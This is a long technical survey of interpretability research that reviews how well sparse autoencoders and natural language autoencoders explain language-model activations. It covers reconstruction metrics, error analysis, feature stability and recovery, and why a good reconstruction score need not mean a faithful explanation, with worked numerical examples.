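Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and simplified one component at a time. They thought simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger discrepancies. In the compression results, the finding about fit extends to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but these results don't test an explanation of what an attention head does.

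*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studies Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and examines the attention heads that pick out the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. Three dimensions captured only about 65% to 80% of the variance in these heads' keys and queries, but keeping just those three did not change performance on questions with answers labelled A, B, C and D. The simplified heads also worked when the questions had different punctuation or no introduction.

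They recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P. The paper therefore concludes that the three dimensions contain both a general feature, such as "third item in a list", and something specific to the usual letters. Without this test, the general feature alone would have looked like a complete explanation.

Correctly predicting a network's behavior on new inputs doesn't establish its mechanism either. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks where several rules fit the training data equally well. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar ones. But disabling the attention behind these patterns showed that it sometimes suppressed the rule it predicted.

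## Sparse autoencoders and the network's behaviour

Projecting an attention head's keys onto a few directions uses the same directions for every input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a much larger dictionary of directions and represents each activation with a few of them, which differ from one activation to the next. Researchers hope each direction, or feature, stands for one concept, so that an unreadable vector can be described by a short list such as "past tense, legal text, surname".

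### How an SAE takes an activation apart

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write an SAE as two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

h = σ(W_enc·(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·h + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix to get one score per feature, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps every score above a learned threshold. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. For a JumpReLU SAE, the training loss is

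‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of active features)

Other SAEs penalise the sum of the scores instead, and a TopK SAE needs no penalty because k limits the number of active features.

For example, a dictionary might have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with an encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. For the activation (3.1, 4.0), the scores are 3.1, 4.0 and 5.06. If each feature has a threshold of 4.5, only the third stays active, and the decoder returns 5.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.036, 4.048), with a squared error of 0.0064. The first two features together would reconstruct the activation exactly. But with a penalty of λ = 0.1 per active feature, their total loss would be 0.2, compared with 0.1064 for the third feature alone, so training favours the less accurate reconstruction because it uses fewer features.

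Real dictionaries are far larger. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* gave its SAEs 46,080 features each. The three SAEs it examines most closely averaged 28 to 69 active features per token. Good reconstruction isn't enough to show that the network itself uses these features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the dictionary is still barely reproducible across random seeds.

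### How a weak baseline inflates loss recovered

To test an SAE's effect on behaviour, researchers replace the network's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, and often report the result as loss recovered. This score depends heavily on how they remove the activation for comparison.

One of the GPT-2 SAEs raised the loss by 0.145, which is a 16% increase in perplexity. If setting the activation to zero raised the loss by 10, this SAE would still recover 98.6% of the loss.

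Setting the activations to zero is a weak baseline because it gives the later layers an input unlike anything in training, and almost any plausible vector would do better. The rise in loss itself is more informative, especially when expressed as a percentage increase in perplexity.

The predictions can change even when the score is perfect, because the loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token. Suppose the network gives that token 50% and two others 40% and 10%. If splicing in the SAE swaps the last two probabilities, the loss stays the same, so loss recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

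### SAE errors compared with random errors

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors are more harmful than their size suggests. Gurnee replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at just one token, so it didn't come only from errors accumulating across the text. For SAEs trained on the output of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

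Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed that an SAE's reconstruction error changes the network's output more than a random disturbance of the same length, but they questioned the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random directions don't reflect this. Lee and Heimersheim therefore took the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled it to the length of the SAE's error, and added it to the original activation. These disturbances generally caused about as much KL divergence as the SAE's reconstruction. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

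An earlier attempt at a fairer baseline moved each activation towards another one. This also subtracts part of the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that the subtraction does extra damage by itself.

SAE errors therefore no longer look unusually harmful for their size. But the better baseline also disturbs activations along directions in which real activations differ. An SAE error does about as much harm as adding a vector of the same length along the difference between activations from two other contexts, so treating the error as harmless noise relies on the wrong comparison.

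### What the errors contain

Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict the SAE errors from the activations. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, such a map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector. For most of the SAEs, a linear map also explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

Shrinkage could explain only part of why SAE error is predictable. An SAE that always returned 0.9·x would have a perfectly predictable error of 0.1·x, but that error would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the activation x. The predicted errors had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation. Engels and colleagues conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

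The rest of the error, which no linear map could predict, is harder to remove. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held roughly fixed, it stayed about constant as the dictionaries grew, although it shrank somewhat in other layers. A better encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed this part. Larger SAEs also had their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Bigger dictionaries alone therefore seem unlikely to eliminate the errors.

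Both parts of the error affect the network's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. The errors can also be essential to a particular behaviour. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines a circuit of SAE features that Gemma 2 2B uses to match a verb to its subject across a relative clause. The circuit includes the SAE errors as separate components, and removing them destroyed the model's performance. An explanation of this behaviour that lists only the features is therefore incomplete.

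### Training on the network's output

The end-to-end study of GPT-2 trained some SAEs on the KL divergence to make them preserve the network's behaviour. With the same number of active features, these SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary ones did, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that raised the loss by similar amounts:

| What the SAE learned to match | Active features per token | Rise in loss |
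|---|---|---|
| The activation at layer 6 | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| The final predictions | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| The final predictions and all later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained only on the final predictions matched the original activations much worse in every later layer. The spliced network therefore reached similar predictions through different computations, perhaps using a transformation in a later layer that the original network uses for something else. The third SAE, which was also trained to match the later activations, mostly avoided this problem. Its errors in the later layers were very similar to those of the ordinary SAE.

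A researcher who looked only at the rise in loss and the number of active features would choose an output-trained SAE. But if the aim is to learn how the network works, the choice between the last two rows depends on the later activations, which splice-in loss doesn't measure. Lee and Heimersheim also found that pushing activations along individual output-trained feature directions affected the predictions no more strongly than pushing them along ordinary SAE feature directions.

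### Equal error and sparsity, different information

Two errors of the same size can affect an output differently, as in the earlier example with h1 and h2. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, July 2026) proves a stronger result for SAEs. Two reconstructions with the same squared error and sparsity can each preserve a linear readout that the other distorts, even when a researcher refits the readout to each reconstruction.

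In a two-sentence example, sentence A is in the past tense and has the activation (1, 0), and sentence B is about law and has the activation (0, 1). The dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each sentence needs one feature. Reconstruction P halves the first coordinate, and reconstruction Q halves the second.

The readouts are two probes, one that should output 1 for past tense and 0 otherwise, and one that does the same for law. Each is a ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty of 0.5 times the squared weights. On the original activations, the past-tense probe's weight w minimises

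½(w − 1)² + ½w²

so w = 0.5 and the probe outputs 0.5 for sentence A. On reconstruction P, the coordinate is 0.5 instead of 1, so the probe minimises ½(0.5w − 1)² + ½w². This gives w = 0.4 and an output of 0.2.

| | Sentence A | Sentence B | Squared error | Past-tense probe on A | Law probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
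| Q | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

P weakens the signal for tense and Q weakens the signal for law, but neither squared error nor sparsity can distinguish them. Averaging the distortion over all possible readouts wouldn't help either, because the averages are equal. (Deshpande's own construction lengthens a coordinate, which changes the probe's output but moves it closer to 1. Shortening one makes the harm easier to see.)

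Without the penalty, the past-tense probe could double its weight and recover fully. A network's later layers can't adjust this way because their weights are fixed. A layer that reads the first coordinate directly would get 0.5 from P instead of 1.

Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. One SAE in each pair had an extra term in its loss that penalised changes in the readouts. At nearly equal reconstruction error, the extra term reduced distortion of the readouts by 10.6% to 11.4%. Of the random readouts tested, 67% to 69% were clearly less distorted with the new SAE, but 9% to 10% were clearly less distorted with the ordinary one.

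When Deshpande spliced the SAEs into the network, the new SAEs caused 1% to 3% less KL divergence on web text than the ordinary ones. But on a task in which the network must choose which of two names completes a sentence, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs. A lower average KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE better preserves the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

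### When an SAE lowers the loss

A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, whereas most language models generate text from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) spliced SAEs into two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. In early layers, SAEs with few active features reduced the loss on masked tokens. The effect was absent or much weaker in comparable left-to-right models. Wang and colleagues present this as part of a favourable trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

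A lower loss means that the predictions match the text better, whereas fidelity requires them to match the network's original predictions. Suppose the network gives the correct token 50% and another token 50%, and the network with the autoencoder's reconstruction spliced in gives them 60% and 40%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so loss recovered is above 100%. The KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions is 0.02, whereas it would be 0 if they matched.

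A surrogate that outperforms its target must differ from it in some way that affects the output. One-token attention did better than the original network on deeply nested brackets because it removed the attention weight on the wrong keys. An SAE might similarly remove noise that masking introduces into a diffusion model's early activations. Knowing this would help improve the model, but an explanation of the model's actual predictions would have to include the noise.

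### SAE features on unfamiliar inputs

An SAE can still fit well after the network changes. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the base version of Dream and spliced them into the instruction-tuned version. In five of the six layers tested, these SAEs worked about as well as SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version, even while the model was responding to instructions. In the deepest layer, they raised the loss much more.

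Probes offer a stricter test of individual features. If an SAE finds the concepts a network uses, a probe that reads only a few SAE features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on new kinds of input. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), using probes that detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B.

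They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are text added to a prompt to get around a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on both sets. SAE probes with five or more features came close to it on familiar prompts but transferred worse to the new ones, although the team had expected them to transfer better. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, but the SAE probes still transferred worse than the linear probe.

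The SAEs still helped the team check the data. Their features showed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a difference that a probe could have used as a shortcut. The team removed this and similar differences before the comparison, so the SAEs may have contributed to the linear probe's success. The team nevertheless gave SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and similar ones from other groups.

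Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary methods more broadly, on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. They did no better on average when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse than logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, on eight test sets with altered inputs.

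The choice of baseline mattered here too. The original probes read only the last token of a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the SAE probes outperformed the ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also read the whole prompt.

Better reconstruction hasn't clearly made SAEs more useful for probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probe performance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on tasks like these. Deshpande's new training objective didn't help either in a test on one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M. Probes limited to five features had an AUC 0.004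 lower with the SAE trained on the new objective than with the ordinary one.

Some researchers who work with SAEs dispute what these comparisons measure. Sam Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiments test whether classifiers benefit from relying on a few sensible concepts. He thinks a fair test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe can use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the gap still suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concept.

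Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, objects that such evaluations have mostly used clean labels and inputs similar to the training data, so they may understate the value of SAEs in practice. This objection applies less to the two studies above, because both tested new kinds of input and Kantamneni and colleagues also tested incorrect labels. However, their eight altered test sets are a small sample.

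Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a small experiment similar to the one Marks proposes, but with a language model instead of a person. For three of the tasks on which SAE probes transferred badly, the model read descriptions of the eight main features and ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on altered inputs by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than it had fallen when the inputs were altered.

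One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", and the altered prompts were French translations. The best feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", fitted the task exactly. The feature's AUC was 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded less to every translation than to the English, and not at all to the French. Selecting features by their descriptions couldn't have solved this problem, because the description was wrong about French.

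## Sparse autoencoders and the network's own features

An SAE can reconstruct activations closely and still give the wrong list of features. This is hard to detect in a language model, because nobody knows the right list. Researchers therefore also test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose.

### Activations built from known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. To make each activation, they picked about 20 of these directions at random, multiplied each by a random strength and added the results. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active features, so both settings matched the data. They counted a true feature as found if some dictionary direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

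When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to recover the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because it allows exactly the same number of active features for every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

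In a second version, the most common features occurred up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

A rough calculation shows how a wrong dictionary can fit so well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes 0.35², or about 12%, of its squared length. If each of 20 directions removes 12% of what is left, 0.88²⁰, or 8%, remains. A careful search through a random dictionary could therefore explain about nine-tenths of the variance. An SAE's encoder computes all its features in one step, so it would do worse, but an SAE can clearly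 get a respectable score without finding the true directions.

Two SAEs that explain about the same share of the variance can also differ in how well they recover the true features. On a benchmark with correlated features, a TopK SAE with 20 active features and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 both explained about 89% to 90% of the variance. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest dictionary direction was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

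### How the true dictionary can have a higher error

Training sometimes favours a wrong dictionary over the correct one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this happens when an SAE is limited to fewer features per activation than the activation contains.

Suppose a network represents formal writing by the direction (1, 0) and legal subject matter by (0, 1). Legal texts are usually formal, so the two features are correlated. Suppose also that an SAE has two dictionary entries but can use only one at a time. The table compares the true dictionary with a mixed one, which keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71).

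| Kind of text | Number in ten | Activation | Squared error, true dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and legal | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Formal only | 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Legal only | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The mixed dictionary has an eighth of the true dictionary's error, but it is wrong about the network. It rebuilds an informal legal text as (0.5, 0.5), so a researcher would conclude that the network represents the text as partly formal. If the SAE could use two features at once, the true dictionary would have no error, but the mixed one would still fail on informal legal texts, because rebuilding (0, 1) would take a negative amount of "formal", which these SAEs don't allow.

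Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for SAEs whose encoder and decoder share weights, when the true features are at right angles to each other. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE can use, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. In an artificial example with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, they limited the SAEs to five active features. The true dictionary had an error of 4.88, and the trained one 2.73. Researchers usually compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given number of active features, which here would lead them to reject the correct SAE.

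Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with the opposite sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Allowing too many active features also causes mixing, though many dictionary entries still stayed correct in their experiments.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the limit on active features by measuring the average absolute cosine between dictionary directions, since mixing features makes the directions more alike. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true number of active features. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the measure gives a limit of about 200 to 250, close to the limit at which probes that read a few SAE features work best. Most public SAEs use fewer than 100. The minimum is sometimes broad, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out limits that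 are clearly too low. A low limit can't be the main reason for the failures in the 3,200-feature experiment, where the target number of active features matched the true average.

### When recovery is possible

Even an SAE with the true dictionary can get the active features wrong. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third features point in opposite directions. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two nearly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which rebuild the activation exactly but understate the strongest feature and miss the third. The network's later layers receive the same two numbers, so they couldn't recover the original strengths either.

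One activation can also have several equally good descriptions. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the activation (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second, and also the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different features. Training runs that learn the same dictionary may therefore still find different features in the same text.

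Several proofs give conditions under which an SAE finds the true features. Cui and colleagues prove this for features so rare that two hardly ever occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires a limit on the number of features in each data point, among other conditions. Nelson and colleagues require low reconstruction error, enough data, and features that are distinct from one another and occur in varied combinations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that proofs like Cui and colleagues' depend on specific assumptions about the data.

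Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present the most optimistic theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features, that the features' directions are distinct enough to tell these sums apart, and that the features occur in all combinations. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer features per input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many features for some inputs. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the features will approximately recover the most common ones, if the limit on active features is set suitably. This agrees with the artificial data, where the SAEs found mostly common features.

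Researchers can't check these assumptions directly in a language model without already knowing its features. They can only test what the assumptions predict, for example that different SAEs should learn the same features.

### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that kept some weights at or near random values. One version had a fixed random decoder, so its feature directions couldn't change. Another had a fixed random encoder, the part that largely determines when each feature is active. A third could train its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

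The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probes identify concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The editing test transfers feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It measures whether the model then places Paris in Japan while its other answers about Paris, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

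| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well each description predicted where its feature was active. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random start. They conclude that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. A dictionary with 73,728 entries will contain some that match a given concept by chance, which may explain why probes on a single feature do so well.

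The conclusion about the tests seems right, but these results are weaker evidence that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Across three layers from two models, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better single-feature probes in 21 and better editing scores in 20. The versions with random parts also still learned a great deal, since a random decoder was paired with a trained encoder and a random encoder with a trained decoder. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The version that matched the trained SAE at editing could therefore have learned partial copies of the true features.

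TopK had no special advantage here, since its partly random versions also came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to language models. But they also argue that these tests can't detect whether an SAE recovers the true features, so a small gap between the trained and partly random versions can't show that TopK failed to recover them.

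### SAEs trained on networks that learned nothing

Another check is to randomise the network and train SAEs on it as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model describe a sample of the features. In many settings, the descriptions predicted the features' activity about as well as they did for the trained network, and reconstruction quality was also similar. The trained and randomised networks differed more in the smallest models.

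The descriptions scored near chance in a control that gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared. The SAEs on randomised networks had therefore found something real in the text. A network with random weights can pass on structure that was already in its input. Suppose the input is x = D·z, where z is a list of features, mostly zeros, and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

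W·x = (W·D)·z

The feature list is the same and only the directions have changed. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear layers can also preserve, and perhaps strengthen, this kind of structure.

Like a probe, an SAE can show that an activation contains information about legal vocabulary even when the network has learned nothing about law.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from randomised networks. In the trained models, features responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In the randomised models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average description score fails to show that SAEs learn more from trained networks, and they explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

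### Two training runs, two lists of features

If a network has one true list of features and SAEs recover it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of such SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them for an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, and SAEs with 32,000 features shared 42% for Pythia 160M. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

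Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other SAE detected something unrelated. A researcher who finds no deception feature in one SAE therefore has little evidence that the network lacks one, because another training run might have found it.

Agreement is higher in smaller dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs with 15 features and finds that 93.3% match between runs. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to the largest at 131,000. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal components,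 the directions of greatest variance, usually had no overlap and never more than 15%. These results fit the prediction that the most common features keep reappearing.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They also compared designs, counting a feature as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs:

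| SAE design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% |

Among the TopK SAEs, those that fit better had fewer stable features. More training reduced the share of features that almost never reappeared, but this share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

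Training SAEs to match the network's outputs can constrain their features even less. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs trained only to match the network's final predictions learned quite different features when started from different weights, while ordinary SAEs learned similar ones.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs mostly make small adjustments to random directions, and these comparisons help test that. In one of their runs, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against a final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still close to where they started. But two runs start from unrelated directions. If each unit-length direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start, the learned part has length 0.6, so even if two runs learn the same thing, their directions will have a cosine of only about 0.6 × 0.6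 = 0.36. Gerasimov and colleagues required a cosine of 0.7 to count a feature as reappearing, so the features that reappeared in GPT-2 must have moved much further from their starting directions. The suspicion remains plausible for features that don't reappear, which are the majority in the large Llama dictionaries.

### What the unstable features are

An unstable feature may not be noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs spanned much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a case, each SAE finds the plane but divides it differently, so a claim about the plane would hold up better than a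 claim about any one feature in it.

The stable features also matter more to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the SAE's reconstruction and spliced the result into the network. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and the next-token predictions far more.

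Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features the network uses. A useful division is enough for some purposes. When the DeepMind team used SAE features to find a shortcut in its training prompts, anyone could confirm the finding by reading the prompts, so it didn't matter whether another SAE would have had the same feature. A claim that the network computes with particular features needs more evidence, because a different SAE would lead to a different account of the same computation.

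### Tests that separate the explanations

SAE features might be products of the SAE's training method, structure that the network passes on from its input, or the units in which the network computes. Checking whether the same features appear across training runs helps test the first possibility. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable features collapsed, although descriptions of the features could still score highly. This result also complicates the idea that SAEs on random networks recover the structure of the input, because if they had recovered one definite list of features, other runs should have found the same list.

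But a stable feature can still be wrong. In the example of formal and legal texts, the dictionary with the lowest error is almost exactly the mixed one, so every successful training run would find it. JumpReLU is more stable than TopK on GPT-2, yet it recovered far fewer of the true features in the artificial data.

Interventions can reveal a mixed feature. If later layers use formality and legal content separately, strengthening the diagonal feature will make the output more formal and increase its legal content, whereas strengthening a true feature will change only one. The editing test in the table measures such side effects, but it first learns which set of features to transfer, so several mixed features could pass together even if each would fail alone. It would be stricter to choose a single feature in advance and predict what should and shouldn't change.

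Board games let researchers check features against a known answer, because the rules determine the position at every move. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones, which is evidence that training produced that structure. A researcher could test whether the network uses a particular feature by editing that feature and checking whether the predicted moves change, as Li and colleagues did with Othello.

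## Natural-language descriptions scored by reconstruction

A person or a language model has to label an SAE's features after training, and the label can be wrong, as it was for the "living room" feature that missed the French phrase. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces the description directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and presented it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the target network turns an activation into English, and another turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so a description can score well and still be false.

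### From activation to English and back

The two copies are the verbalizer and the reconstructor. They handle an activation h, rescaled to length 1, in this way:

1. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target network, reads a prompt asking for a description, with h (scaled up) in place of one token's starting vector.
2. It writes a few short passages of English, z.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z. A learned matrix and constant convert its activation at the last token into a guess, ĥ.
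4. The error is ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through sampled text, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

A low reconstruction error doesn't require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added two things. The first was a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The team then fine-tuned the verbalizer to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. Claude never saw the activations, so the lists are guesses about their contents. The warm start alone gave an R² of about 0.3 to 0.4.

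The other addition was a penalty during the main training on the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current word choices and those it would have made just after the warm start. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 recovered 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish even though R² rose.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

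Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using the reconstruction score as a test of the description. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The score depends only on the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.
2. A description therefore scores well if it identifies the activation, meaning that it gives the reconstructor enough information to find the right vector.
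3. A description can identify an activation without a true account of what the activation does in the network.
4. A false account lowers the score only if its wording moves the rebuilt vector further from the original, and it may not.
5. So a good score doesn't establish that the description is true of what the activation does.

They call the property that the score tests sufficiency, and the property that readers want faithfulness.

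Suppose a network is given "36 + 59 =" and works out the answer digit by digit, but the verbalizer writes, "The text is '36 + 59 ='. The model is looking up the answer in a memorised table." The network computes its activation from the text alone, so a reconstructor could rebuild the activation exactly by running its layers on the quotation and ignoring the other sentence. The description would get a perfect score even though that sentence is false, and correcting it would not change the score.

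The reconstructor can also use false words to identify an activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes "German" for every French text and "French" for every German one. The reconstructor is trained on these descriptions, so it learns to turn "German" into activations for French text. The score is again perfect, although every claim about the language is false.

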